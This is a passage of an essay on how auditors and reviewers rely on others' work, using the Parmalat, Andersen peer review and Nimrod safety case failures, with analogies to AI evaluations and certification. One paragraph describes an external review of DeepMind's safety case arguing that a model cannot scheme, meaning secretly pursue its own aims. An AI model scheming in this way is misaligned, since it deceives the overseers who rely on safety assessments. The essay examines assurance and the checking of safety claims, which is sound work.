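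Deloitte also had warnings about Parmalat from its own network, which outside readers of the accounts did not have. Its Brazilian firm audited Parmalat's largest overseas subsidiary, and in March 2001 an auditor there, Wanderley Olivetti, raised questions with the Italian firm, according to The Independent. He did so again in 2002, and the Italian firm reportedly hinted that questions about suspicious transactions with Bonlat could harm its relationship with Parmalat (Accountancy Age, *Auditor raised Parmalat concerns in 2001*). Deloitte's Luxembourg firm wrote in three reports that a Parmalat company's directors had not supplied enough evidence for the value of its stakes in two other Parmalat companies. Deloitte has always denied wrongdoing.

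Deloitte did try to verify a large offshore asset, about €500 million that Parmalat supposedly held in a Cayman Islands fund. Parmalat could not verify the money, which was part of the reason Deloitte refused to sign off the group's half-year accounts in November 2003. Parmalat promised to sell its stake in the fund, then announced that it couldn't, and failed to repay a €150 million bond on time. The imaginary bank account supposedly held about eight times as much, but it belonged to a subsidiary that Deloitte did not audit.

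### Defences and court rulings

Both firms said that others had deceived them. Penca, by then head of Grant Thornton in Italy, told the press, "If anything, it was we who were victims of grave fraud" (Taipei Times, 2003). Accounting Today's *Deloitte CEO Blames Parmalat Audit Firm* reports that Bill Parrett, Deloitte's global chief executive, suggested that Grant Thornton's Italian firm had lied to Deloitte's people.

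If Parrett was right, another professional firm deliberately deceived Deloitte, and deception is harder to guard against than an honest mistake. But Deloitte could have learned the truth about the money from the bank instead of taking Grant Thornton's word for it. Grant Thornton's defence is even weaker if it accepted the letter from the client, because auditors ask a bank for confirmation to check whether the client is telling the truth.

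Deloitte also argued that Italian law required the group auditor to examine only 51% of the group's assets, and that Bonlat belonged to the 49% left to other auditors. Ferrarini and Giudici reject the idea that lax Italian rules were to blame. They cite a Milan court's ruling on the auditor of the Ferruzzi group, another Italian company that had collapsed. The ruling came in October 1999, the year Deloitte took over. The court held that a main auditor may not accept a secondary auditor's work uncritically, but must check the other auditor's procedures and look at the documents. A rule about how much the main auditor must examine itself therefore does not settle how far it may rely on other auditors for the rest.

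A company can also exploit a 51% rule if it knows in advance which assets the group auditor will examine. If it scattered a hundred false entries at random among its subsidiaries, an auditor that examined half of the assets would probably come across several dozen of them. But if the company knows which half the auditor will examine, it can put all hundred in the other half. Parmalat allegedly designed Bonlat for this purpose. The calculations with the testing firm and the insurer assumed that nobody was hiding mistakes from the second auditor. When somebody is, even a careful second auditor's approval can have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the part it didn't examine.

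Grant Thornton's international organisation expelled its Italian firm in January 2004. In July, Consob removed the firm from the register of auditors allowed to audit listed companies, after finding that it had not followed adequate procedures. JURIST's *Parmalat and Bank of America reach $100 million settlement* (2009) reports that a Milan court sentenced Parmalat's founder, Calisto Tanzi, to ten years in prison. A court also sentenced Bianchi.

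The American lawsuits did much less to establish what one auditor owes when it relies on another. Bondi sued Grant Thornton for at least $10 billion, and in 2006 a judge entered a default judgment on liability against its Italian firm, without a trial of the evidence, because the firm had not responded to the complaint. The investors' case against Deloitte depended on whether its international organisation and its US firm were legally responsible for what the Italian firm did. *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (Kaplan, 2009) describes evidence that the international organisation controlled the national firms' audit methods and software. Compliance Week reports that the judge let the investors' case go ahead against the international organisations and US firms of both networks.

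Later in 2009 the same judge dismissed Bondi's claims against Grant Thornton's international organisation and US firm, which had argued that Parmalat could not recover damages for wrongdoing it had taken part in. An appeals court decided in 2012 that these claims belonged in an Illinois state court, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Holds District Court Must Mandatorily Abstain from Deciding Parmalat State* (2012). A federal court in Illinois nevertheless ruled for Grant Thornton. A second appeals court reversed that ruling in 2014 because the federal court had no authority to decide the merits, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Parmalat Capital Finance Ltd. v. Grant Thornton International* (2014). None of these rulings decided whether Deloitte should have examined Grant Thornton's work more closely.

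The threat of lawsuits also probably didn't make Italian auditors much more careful. Ferrarini and Giudici argue that Italy's rules on auditors' liability were stricter than the American ones, but they found only six reported cases under those rules, with the first published decision in 1992. An auditor deciding in 1999 whether to spend a week reviewing another firm's files had little reason to expect that a court would ever examine that decision.

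### Taking responsibility for another auditor's work

The current international standard for group audits is ISA 600 (Revised), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It applies to financial periods that began on or after 15 December 2023. Under the standard, a firm that does audit work on part of the group is a component auditor, and its staff count as members of the group auditor's team. The group auditor is fully responsible for the opinion on the group accounts and cannot defend a mistake by saying that the component auditor made it.

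The group auditor first identifies where the group accounts are most likely to be materially wrong. It then decides what work to do on which parts of the group, and who should do it. Before involving a component auditor, it must consider whether that firm is competent and independent and has enough time. The group auditor directs and supervises the component auditor's work. Where the risk of error is high and the component auditor is designing the tests, the group auditor must evaluate whether those tests are suitable. When the component auditor reports back, the group auditor considers the findings and decides whether it needs to see more of the underlying records. If the work is inadequate, either the group auditor or the component auditor must do more.

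A group auditor in Deloitte's position would now have to treat Bonlat as part of its own audit. With two-fifths of the group's reported assets in one offshore account, the auditor would struggle to justify not asking how Grant Thornton planned to confirm the balance. But the standard does not require the group auditor to open every component auditor's file or repeat their tests. It leaves the extent of the review to professional judgement, so two group auditors could both follow it and examine very different amounts of the underlying work.

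Readers normally can't tell from the audit opinion whether the group auditor saw the bank's reply or only another firm's conclusion. ISA 600 forbids the group auditor to mention a component auditor in its report unless a law requires it. Even then, the report must explain that the mention does not reduce the group auditor's responsibility. The reason is sensible, since readers might otherwise think that the group auditor was passing some of the blame to someone else.

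### Dividing responsibility

American rules allow a different arrangement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, has a standard called AS 1206 that lets the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm. It applies to audits of financial years that end on or after 15 December 2024. (An older version of ISA 600 also allowed division where national rules permitted it, but the IAASB later dropped that option.)

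In this case, the lead auditor must obtain a written statement that the other firm is independent and licensed, enquire whether that firm knows the relevant accounting and auditing rules, and address how the firm's figures fit into the group's accounts. It does not have to direct or review the other firm's audit. The required steps mostly concern the other firm's competence and standing, and they would not show whether it had accepted a forged letter.

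In return, the lead auditor's report must state that another firm audited part of the group and how large that part was, for example as a share of total assets or revenue. The lead auditor relies on the other firm's report for its opinion on that part. The SEC's rules also require the company to file the other firm's report, so investors can read it and see who signed it.

If the lead auditor divides responsibility without examining the other firm's work, its opinion should not change an investor's confidence in the subsidiary's figures, but at least the report makes clear why. If the lead auditor takes responsibility and catches some of the other firm's mistakes, its opinion adds evidence. If it takes responsibility but hardly looks at the other firm's files, its opinion adds almost nothing but is worded the same way, so an investor who assumes the files were properly reviewed will be overconfident.

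Taking responsibility can therefore provide more evidence than dividing it, but readers have to trust that the group auditor did the work. Dividing responsibility shows more accurately where the evidence came from. If a second auditor has not examined the first auditor's work, it seems better to say so than to give an unqualified opinion.

Disclosing the other auditor's share of the work is useful only if readers can tell what that share includes. According to Accounting Today, Parmalat's 2002 accounts disclosed that Grant Thornton had done audit work on 49% of the group's assets. An investor could have learned from this figure that Deloitte had left almost half of the assets to another firm, but not that they included most of the supposed cash, or that the other firm was the one the law had just required Parmalat to replace.

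An undivided opinion doesn't mention the other firms that worked on the audit, but in the US the public can look up some of them. Audit firms there must file Form AP with the PCAOB, naming any other accounting firm that did at least 5% of the hours on an audit. The lead auditor remains fully responsible, and the public still can't see which tests the other firms did or how closely the lead auditor reviewed their work.

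### Using a company's internal auditors

Many large companies employ internal auditors to check their records and controls. These auditors know the business well and have often done tests that an outside auditor would otherwise have to do. ISA 610, the IAASB's standard on using internal auditors' work, allows the outside auditor to rely on some of it instead of repeating it, but only under certain conditions.

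The outside auditor must first consider whether the internal auditors are competent, whether their position in the company lets them be objective, and whether they work systematically, with proper quality control. Their objectivity is in doubt if, for instance, they report to the finance director whose figures they are checking. The outside auditor must do more of the work itself where the risk of error is higher or the judgements are harder, and it may not leave the important judgements to the company's employees.

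The outside auditor must then test the internal auditors' work, and must repeat some of it. If the internal auditors checked 200 invoices, the outside auditor might recheck 20 of them or check 20 similar ones. If it found that the internal auditors had misread three, it would have reason to distrust their work on the other 180, which it had not looked at. Checking a sample takes much less work than repeating everything.

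Under ISA 610, an outside auditor that uses the work of a company's internal auditors remains solely responsible for its opinion. An outside organisation that reviews an AI developer's own safety tests is in a similar position, since the first assessor again works for the party under assessment. By the same standard, a reviewer that wanted to rely on the developer's tests would have to repeat at least a few of them, not just read the developer's report.

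### Work that the second auditor cannot direct

A group auditor can usually, in principle, tell a component auditor what to do. The institute that endorses the testing firm's report, in the example from the beginning, cannot direct the firm in this way. It arrives after the tests are over, and the firm may refuse to show it anything that is not in the report. Assurance standards outside financial audits cover situations closer to the institute's.

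ISAE 3000 (Revised), the general standard for such work, applies to assurance reports dated on or after 15 December 2015. An assurance provider, or "practitioner", that wants to use the work of another practitioner outside its own team must be able to be involved in that work enough to accept responsibility for its own conclusion. It must also evaluate whether the work is adequate for its purposes. The standard does not set fixed tests for this. A practitioner might talk to the other firm, examine some of its records or do extra tests, depending on how much the conclusion relies on that firm's work.

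ISSA 5000, the IAASB's newer standard for sustainability reports, covers the problem in more detail. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though practitioners may adopt it earlier. Under the standard, if the practitioner can direct, supervise and review another firm's work, that firm may be part of the practitioner's own team, much like a component auditor under ISA 600. Otherwise, the firm is classed as "another practitioner".

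Suppose a carmaker publishes its total emissions, including those of a steel supplier. The supplier's assurance provider has already checked the steel figures, and the practitioner checking the carmaker's total has no authority over that provider. Under ISSA 5000, the practitioner may still use the provider's work after considering whether the provider is competent and whether the work is suitable in scope and adequate for this purpose. If the provider checked only electricity use, its report cannot support a figure that also includes emissions from burning coal. If the practitioner can't get enough evidence about the provider's work, it must get evidence from somewhere else or, failing that, qualify its conclusion or decline to give one.

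This is the closest that accounting rules come to one organisation's endorsement of another's AI audit. The rules allow a second auditor to rely on work that it neither directed nor repeated, but only if it has a reason to think that this particular piece of work is good enough. The first auditor's general reputation does not count as such a reason, and neither does a peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's quality controls.

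If the institute followed ISSA 5000, it could not read only the testing firm's summary and then issue an assurance conclusion that the model is unable to break into networks. It would first have to ask how the firm chose its 50 tasks, whether they suit the claim, and what evidence there is that the scoring worked. The firm might answer convincingly without letting the institute repeat any tests. The institute's conclusion would then be reasonable but would still rest on the firm's results.

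These standards bind only practitioners who carry out an assurance engagement under them. An institute that just posts two sentences of agreement on its website isn't bound by them, and it need not explain what it examined unless a contract or an AI audit law requires it to. Parmalat's investors could at least read in the accounts that a second firm had audited 49% of the assets.

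## Arthur Andersen's peer review: endorsing the auditor instead of the audit

Under the peer review system that American accounting firms used from 1977 to 2002, almost every firm that audited public companies had another firm examine its practice every three years and give an opinion on it. At the end of 2001, Deloitte & Touche finished its review of Arthur Andersen and gave it a clean opinion. Andersen audited Enron, a Houston energy trader that had just filed for bankruptcy after admitting that its accounts since 1997 were wrong.

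Deloitte's opinion was about Andersen's quality controls, and Deloitte never opened the files of the Enron audit. An Enron shareholder might still have mistaken the opinion for a sign that the Enron audit had been good after all.

### What Deloitte examined

Enron announced on 8 November 2001 that it would correct its accounts, according to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy. Deloitte was due to present the findings of its review to Andersen less than a week later, according to the *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) of the Public Oversight Board, a private body that supervised peer reviews and was funded by the accounting firms. Lawsuits over the Enron audits soon followed, and Deloitte decided to do more work before giving its opinion. Andersen also asked for the extra work.

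Deloitte then reviewed a sample of audits by Andersen's Houston office, which had done most of the work on Enron and which Deloitte had not visited before. It also read Andersen's policies and training materials on the subjects that had caused trouble at Enron. These included energy trading contracts and special purpose entities, the separate companies Enron had used to keep debts out of its own accounts. Finally, it checked how auditors in Houston and three other offices had handled those subjects for other clients.

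The peer review left out the Enron audit because such reviews typically excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit. Newspaper readers could easily have thought the Enron audit was covered. Accountancy Age ran an early report under the headline *Deloitte to review Enron audit* (2001), and three days later its *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001) told readers to expect an independent investigation of Andersen's work at Enron.

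In early January 2002, Andersen announced that it had passed its peer review. Deloitte had reviewed 240 audits for the year ended 31 August 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*, and had found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists weaknesses Deloitte found in how Andersen documented some procedures, communicated with clients' audit committees and obtained letters in which managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. Deloitte did not consider these serious enough to change its overall opinion.

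The Public Oversight Board checked Deloitte's work in turn. Its staff spent about 700 hours on the review, read Deloitte's working papers, visited most of the offices while Deloitte was there, and agreed that Andersen deserved a clean opinion. The SEC could also inspect the board's files. The peer review had not covered the Enron audit, so more supervision of the review could not reveal what was wrong with that audit. An investor could still have counted Deloitte, the board and the SEC as three layers of checking above Andersen.

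The profession sent audits challenged in lawsuits, which were the most likely to be bad, to a different body, the Quality Control Inquiry Committee. The Public Oversight Board noted that this committee did not meet the people who had done the audit and only occasionally looked at their working papers. It relied mostly on public documents and conversations with other staff at the firm.

### A sound system and a bad audit

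A peer reviewer first examines a firm's system for keeping its audits good, including how it trains and supervises staff and inspects its own work. The reviewer then checks a sample of audit files to see whether staff follow those procedures. Finally, the reviewer gives an unmodified (clean), modified or adverse opinion on the system, often with a letter of comments about smaller problems.

The Public Oversight Board warned that a clean opinion gave no assurance about any individual audit. Suppose an accounting firm does 1,000 audits a year and 20 of them, or 2%, are bad. If a reviewer picks 30 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad audit is

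1 − (980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 951/971) ≈ 46%

So in more than half of such reviews, the reviewer would see only good audits. The reviewer may also miss what is wrong with a bad audit it opens. If it recognises half of the bad audits it opens, the chance that it finds at least one falls to about 26%. Any particular bad audit has only a 3% chance of being in the sample.

A larger sample helps the reviewer judge the firm. If Deloitte had picked 240 of these 1,000 audits at random, it would almost certainly have drawn at least one bad audit, and about five on average. But it would have left about 15 bad audits unopened. It might reasonably have decided that a firm with five bad audits in 240 had a decent system. The clean opinion could then be correct even if one of the unopened audits was Enron's.

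Andersen's quality controls may have been worse than Deloitte thought, but one failed audit doesn't establish that. Deloitte's opinion of those controls also didn't establish whether the Enron audit was good.

### Whether peer reviews identified better auditors

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, tested whether clients learned anything from peer reviews. They found that audit firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost clients after modified or adverse ones. They took this as a sign that the opinions gave credible information about differences in quality. Clients' reactions are indirect evidence, though, because a company might leave a firm with a bad review to avoid looking careless, whatever it thinks of the firm's audits.

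Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, used a more direct measure, malpractice claims from an insurer's private records. They found that the weaknesses reviewers reported helped predict which audit firms would face claims of negligence. This measure is also imperfect, since many bad audits never lead to a claim. But an insurer has good reason to care about claims, and they don't depend on what clients believe about peer review.

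Lennox and Pittman (2010) show that the government inspectors who took over from peer reviewers also relied on the old reports to pick out weaker firms in their first round of inspections.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that peer reviews contained real information about auditors, but they are less informative about Andersen. Most of the roughly 1,200 firms in the programme were far smaller than Andersen, and a clean opinion doesn't help tell the largest firms apart if they all receive one. The Public Oversight Board's report describes three completed reviews of Big Five firms (the five largest) from 2000 to early 2002, all of which ended in clean opinions.

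A peer review opinion can help separate strong firms from weak ones and still barely change an investor's confidence in a single audit. Suppose 90% of firms are strong and 1% of their audits are bad, while 10% of firms are weak and 10% of their audits are bad. An audit by an unknown firm then has a 1.9% chance of being bad. If reviewers give clean opinions to 98% of strong firms and 70% of weak ones, that chance falls to 1.7% after a clean opinion and rises to 6.6% after a modified or adverse one. A modified or adverse opinion is therefore a strong reason to avoid a firm, but a clean one adds little reassurance because most firms get one.

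### The arguments over peer review

Peer review had advantages. The reviewers were working auditors, who know which procedures their colleagues skip when they are in a hurry, and they opened files instead of only reading a firm's quality manual. Firms with poor reviews had to accept remedies, and the profession's peer review committee imposed 103 of them in the year to June 2001. In 19 cases the firm had to employ an outside consultant, for example to check accounts before the firm issued its report. One firm received an adverse report and failed to make the changes it had promised. The committee recommended punishing it, and a hearing panel expelled it in December 2001. In its last report, the Public Oversight Board still maintained that peer review was improving the quality of American audits.

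Critics doubted that peer review worked for the largest firms. According to CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), which cited the Wall Street Journal, SEC staff had prepared a report on the Big Five's peer reviews. The reviews often contained what the staff considered major mistakes, and the final assessments often ignored them. The SEC abandoned the report after Harvey Pitt, a lawyer who had previously worked for all five firms, became its chairman in August 2001, though CNN/Money had no specific evidence that he cancelled it.

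The Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which the Public Oversight Board had set up at the SEC's request, thought that the standards were too general to measure a firm against and that firms with weaker practices could therefore still get clean opinions. The panel also wanted reviewers to treat the Public Oversight Board as their main client, to remind them that they were working for the public. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade body, refused, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress.

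People often suspect rivals of going easy on each other, because a firm that gives a harsh review may receive one later. But a rival also has a motive to be harsh, since it might win clients from a firm it exposes. The evidence from the AICPA's programme does not show which motive was stronger in Deloitte's case. By 2002, however, the Public Oversight Board no longer thought the largest firms should review each other. It proposed annual reviews by the staff of a new independent institute, with no part of a firm's work off limits.

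### Government-backed inspection

Congress chose a similar solution. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, signed on 30 July 2002, created a new oversight board for auditors, as the Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators* explains. This is the PCAOB, whose rules on dividing responsibility came up in the discussion of Parmalat. Its own staff inspect firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and smaller firms at least every three years.

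PCAOB inspectors choose individual audits and examine their files. Part I.A of an inspection report lists the audits in which, in the inspectors' view, the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still be correct. For example, an audit can be deficient because the auditor forgot to confirm a bank balance, even if the money is there.

The latest reports on the largest firms came out on 13 August 2026 and cover 2025 inspections. The rates below are from *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026).

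| Firm or group | Inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 5% |
| PwC | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| These four firms combined | 8% (20% in 2024, 26% in 2023) |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

PwC's figure represents six of 64 audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. These percentages are not estimates of the share of a firm's audits that are deficient, because inspectors often select audits that seem risky instead of choosing them all at random. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, also says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

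CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that random variation explains the improvement in the four firms' inspection results from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. The audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient.

The PCAOB itself changed a great deal during this period. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Canadian Accountant. The PCAOB survived a serious attempt to abolish it, but its budget then fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Demetrios Logothetis now leads what Accounting Today calls a mostly reconstituted board and inspection programme. None of this proves that inspections became weaker, and the PCAOB still reports many failures elsewhere. Its staff found fault with 66% of the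 brokerage-firm audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The current inspectors could re-examine some of the files their predecessors inspected in 2023, without seeing the earlier results. If they found far fewer problems in the same files, much of the improvement would probably be due to the change of inspectors. Without such a test, an investor has to judge the inspector's reliability as well as the auditor's.

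Like peer reviews, the public inspection reports do not name the companies whose audits the inspectors examined, so a shareholder usually can't find out whether her company's audit was among them. The inspectors also keep criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Pittman found that clients did not respond to inspection reports the way they had to peer reviews. The new inspectors were more independent of the firms, but their published reports may have given clients less help in choosing an auditor.

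### Certificates for managing AI

AI developers can now obtain certificates that work similarly to a peer review. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI. Certification bodies examine organisations and certify those that meet the requirements.

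A customer may then want to know whether the certification body is any good. An accreditation body checks this against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers, and since July 2025 also against ISO/IEC 42006. ISO/IEC (2025) says 42006 is meant to help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006*, the standard includes specific criteria for the expertise of certifiers' staff because the market is new. ANAB, a US accreditation body, lists 42006 among the documents for its 42001 programme.

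Suppose the developer of the model in the earlier hacking example has a certificate from an accredited certifier. The hospital manager who is thinking of buying the model would be relying on several examinations of different things:

| Who examines | What they examine | What they do not normally establish |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | The certifier's competence, impartiality and procedures, including some of its audits | Whether the certifier was right about this developer |
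| Certification body | The developer's policies, responsibilities and records | Whether this model's test results are correct |
| Developer or testing firm | The model's performance on 50 intrusion tasks | Whether the model is safe in other respects |

The certifier might examine how the developer decides which tests to run, who approves a release and what happens when a test goes badly. It might also check the records of the hacking test to see whether staff followed the procedure. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how many intrusion tasks a model may solve, and the certifier does not have to run any itself. If the scoring script counted every crash of the simulated network as a failure by the model, the developer could have followed its procedure and still got the wrong result.

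These examinations are still useful. A developer that must record its tests and name the person who approves a release will probably make fewer mistakes than one that improvises, and a competent certifier is more likely to notice when the developer breaks its own policies. The certificate is evidence about how the developer works, but it does not establish that the model cannot break into networks.

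The hospital manager should also check what the certificate covers and when the certifier last visited. A certificate's stated scope may include only some of a company's activities. Certifiers normally return once a year, so a developer can release a new model months after the last visit. The certificate would still be valid, even though the certifier had seen no records about that model.

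## The Nimrod safety case: an adviser who signed off unread reports

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled in mid-air on a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, its crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday call, but their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. A Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people aboard died.

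By then the Ministry of Defence had a large set of documents meant to show that the Nimrod was safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written most of them. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, had signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Deloitte had at least reviewed 240 audits before it endorsed Arthur Andersen.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to examine the wider causes of the accident. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

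### Who did what

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *DesCert* (2022), a study of how to design systems that regulators can certify, cites a definition that also requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". An aircraft's safety case lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each hazard is, and shows how it is controlled.

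British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when the Nimrod had been in service for almost 33 years. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, three parties worked on the Nimrod's safety case. BAE carried out the first two phases for the Ministry's Nimrod project team, which accepted BAE's work and then carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ advised the project team. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance.

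BAE was therefore the first auditor, assessing an aircraft that it and its predecessors had designed, and QinetiQ was the second. The project team was supposed to rely on both, but it also completed the assessment, so it had a stake in finding that the earlier work was good.

Nobody seems to have settled what an "independent adviser" had to do. QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team never properly appointed an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case. Haddon-Cave still held that QinetiQ should have read the reports before signing, and checked that BAE had rated the risks appropriately and included evidence that precautions were in place.

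### Fuel next to a hot pipe

The Nimrod had fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions. The original manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace, which later became part of BAE Systems, connected an extra cooling system to the duct in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel that overflowed during refuelling could then reach metal at about 400 degrees. The crew could not get to the compartment in flight, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

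BAE's analysis listed this hazard as number H73, but BAE had not assessed it properly and had marked it "Open" and "Unclassified". It had left 40% of all hazards open and 30% unclassified. For many of the open ones, it gave only a vague recommendation for further work.

BAE handed over the work at meetings with the project team and QinetiQ in 2004. According to the executive summary, BAE gave both the misleading impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ's representative was not adequately briefed, and neither QinetiQ nor the project team asked the questions that would have exposed the gaps. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the parties handed over and signed off the supposedly complete case "during a PowerPoint session on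 a warm afternoon".

QinetiQ later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports, in breach of the relevant regulations and standards. The project team also signed it off, without reading the reports carefully. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated hazard H73 "Tolerable".

### What each kind of examination would have found

At Parmalat, the forged bank letter could have survived a close reading of the subsidiary's accounts. BAE's most obvious failure was much easier to detect, because a reader could have counted the unfinished entries. Even someone in a hurry would probably have noticed. If 40% of the hazards on a long list are open, a reader who picks five at random has a chance of

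1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

of seeing at least one. An adviser who found two open hazards among the first five would have had good reason to ask about the rest. The adviser could also have asked at the handover meeting, "How many hazards are still open?" BAE might have given a misleading answer, but then its own reports would have contradicted it.

The project team did eventually consider H73 and still judged the risk tolerable, so noticing that it was open would not have been enough to save the aircraft. George Baber, who led the team as a group captain, told the inquest that the team had made mistakes in the hazard assessment. Army Technology reports that he called placing fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe a "fundamental design flaw".

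QinetiQ would have needed to examine the evidence behind the rating to challenge it. The aircraft's history included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this rupture should have been a wake-up call. A reviewer who compared the leak and duct records would have seen that fuel escaped from the system and that the duct could fail, which were the two parts of the hazard.

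An engineer could also have inspected the aircraft. Drawings and records might not show how close a coupling was to the duct, or how maintenance staff dealt with leaks. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew the aircraft best, but they had no part in drawing up the safety case and very few of them knew it existed. An adviser might have learned more from a day with them than from another meeting with BAE.

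Outside reviewers of AI safety cases can do serious work from the text alone. A team of six spent about four person-months reviewing a published argument by Google DeepMind that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how each member first read the paper separately and noted concerns, after which the team searched for counterarguments and weighed the evidence. The team had limited contact with the developer, so this was a report review. QinetiQ, by contrast, signed off the Nimrod reports without reading them.

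### Why nobody looked harder

Haddon-Cave thought the work was undermined from the beginning by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to complete and hardly expected it to reveal anything.

The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were real evidence about the aircraft, but the early years could not establish that frequent mid-air refuelling was safe. For about the first 20 years the Nimrod did not have its permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF began to use the fleet more heavily only in the late 1990s. Even the later flights were weak evidence against a rare accident that needs a leak and a hot surface at the same moment. BAE, the project team and QinetiQ could each have relied too heavily on this record without copying one another. Their agreement that the aircraft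 was safe would then have added little to the evidence from the flights themselves.

The project team also had to support operations in Afghanistan and Iraq and keep old aircraft flying because their replacements were late. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a Ministry preoccupied with saving money and reorganising itself. Its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in about five years. Baber told the Review that at times he lacked supervision and felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained why Baber and a colleague had given the safety case too little attention, but he did not think they excused it.

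In 1998 an official team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had already called for highly attentive management, because the RAF was trying to do as much as before with fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Participants at a meeting about the team's report dismissed its concerns as uninformed "crew-room level" comment.

The British railways had similar trouble with audits. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recalled that Major Holden, a former railway inspector, had told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. They checked whether a company was complying with its safety case but seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. The inquiry began publishing its findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started.

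### How an endorsement can reduce checking

QinetiQ behaved like the automatic endorser in the earlier calculations, whose approval adds no evidence. Such an endorsement can still do harm if readers mistake it for a real check and cancel a check of their own.

In the invented example, the testing firm approves 400 unsound AI systems. Suppose the insurer normally checks each approved system itself before insuring it and catches half of the unsound ones, so it insures the other 200. If an institute starts endorsing all of the firm's reports and this reassures the insurer enough that it stops checking, it will insure all 400, twice as many as before.

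A second auditor that does some real work can also leave the insurer worse off. The report reviewer in the same example catches 96 of the 400 mistakes and leaves 304. The results then depend on what the insurer does:

| Second auditor | Insurer's own check | Unsound systems insured |
|---|---|---|
| None | Catches half | 200 |
| Automatic endorser | Stops | 400 |
| Report reviewer | Stops | 304 |
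| Report reviewer | Catches half of what remains | 152 |
| Independent re-performer | Stops | 80 |

With the report reviewer, the insurer can reduce its own checking a little without losing protection. It breaks even if its check still catches about 34% of the remaining 304 mistakes, which leaves roughly 200. If it catches less, adding the reviewer has made things worse overall. With the independent re-performer, the insurer could sensibly stop checking altogether, since only 80 mistakes would remain. Checking less because someone else has checked can therefore be reasonable, provided the insurer cuts back no more than the other person's work justifies. It is easy to cut back too far when an endorsement does not explain what its author examined.

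First auditors may also become less careful. Suppose the testing firm expects the reviewer to find its errors, so it rushes its tests and mistakenly approves 600 unsound systems instead of 400. The reviewer would catch 24% of them and miss the other 456, which is more than the 400 the firm approved when it worked carefully and alone.

In the Nimrod case, each party could rely on someone else. The project team had reports from BAE, which knew the aircraft's design, and the signature of QinetiQ, the independent adviser. QinetiQ had seen BAE present the work as complete to a customer that seemed satisfied. BAE had recommended further work on many of the open hazards, which left them for somebody else to resolve. But BAE, unlike the other two, knew how much was unfinished. According to the Review, its presentation lulled the project team and QinetiQ into a false sense of security.

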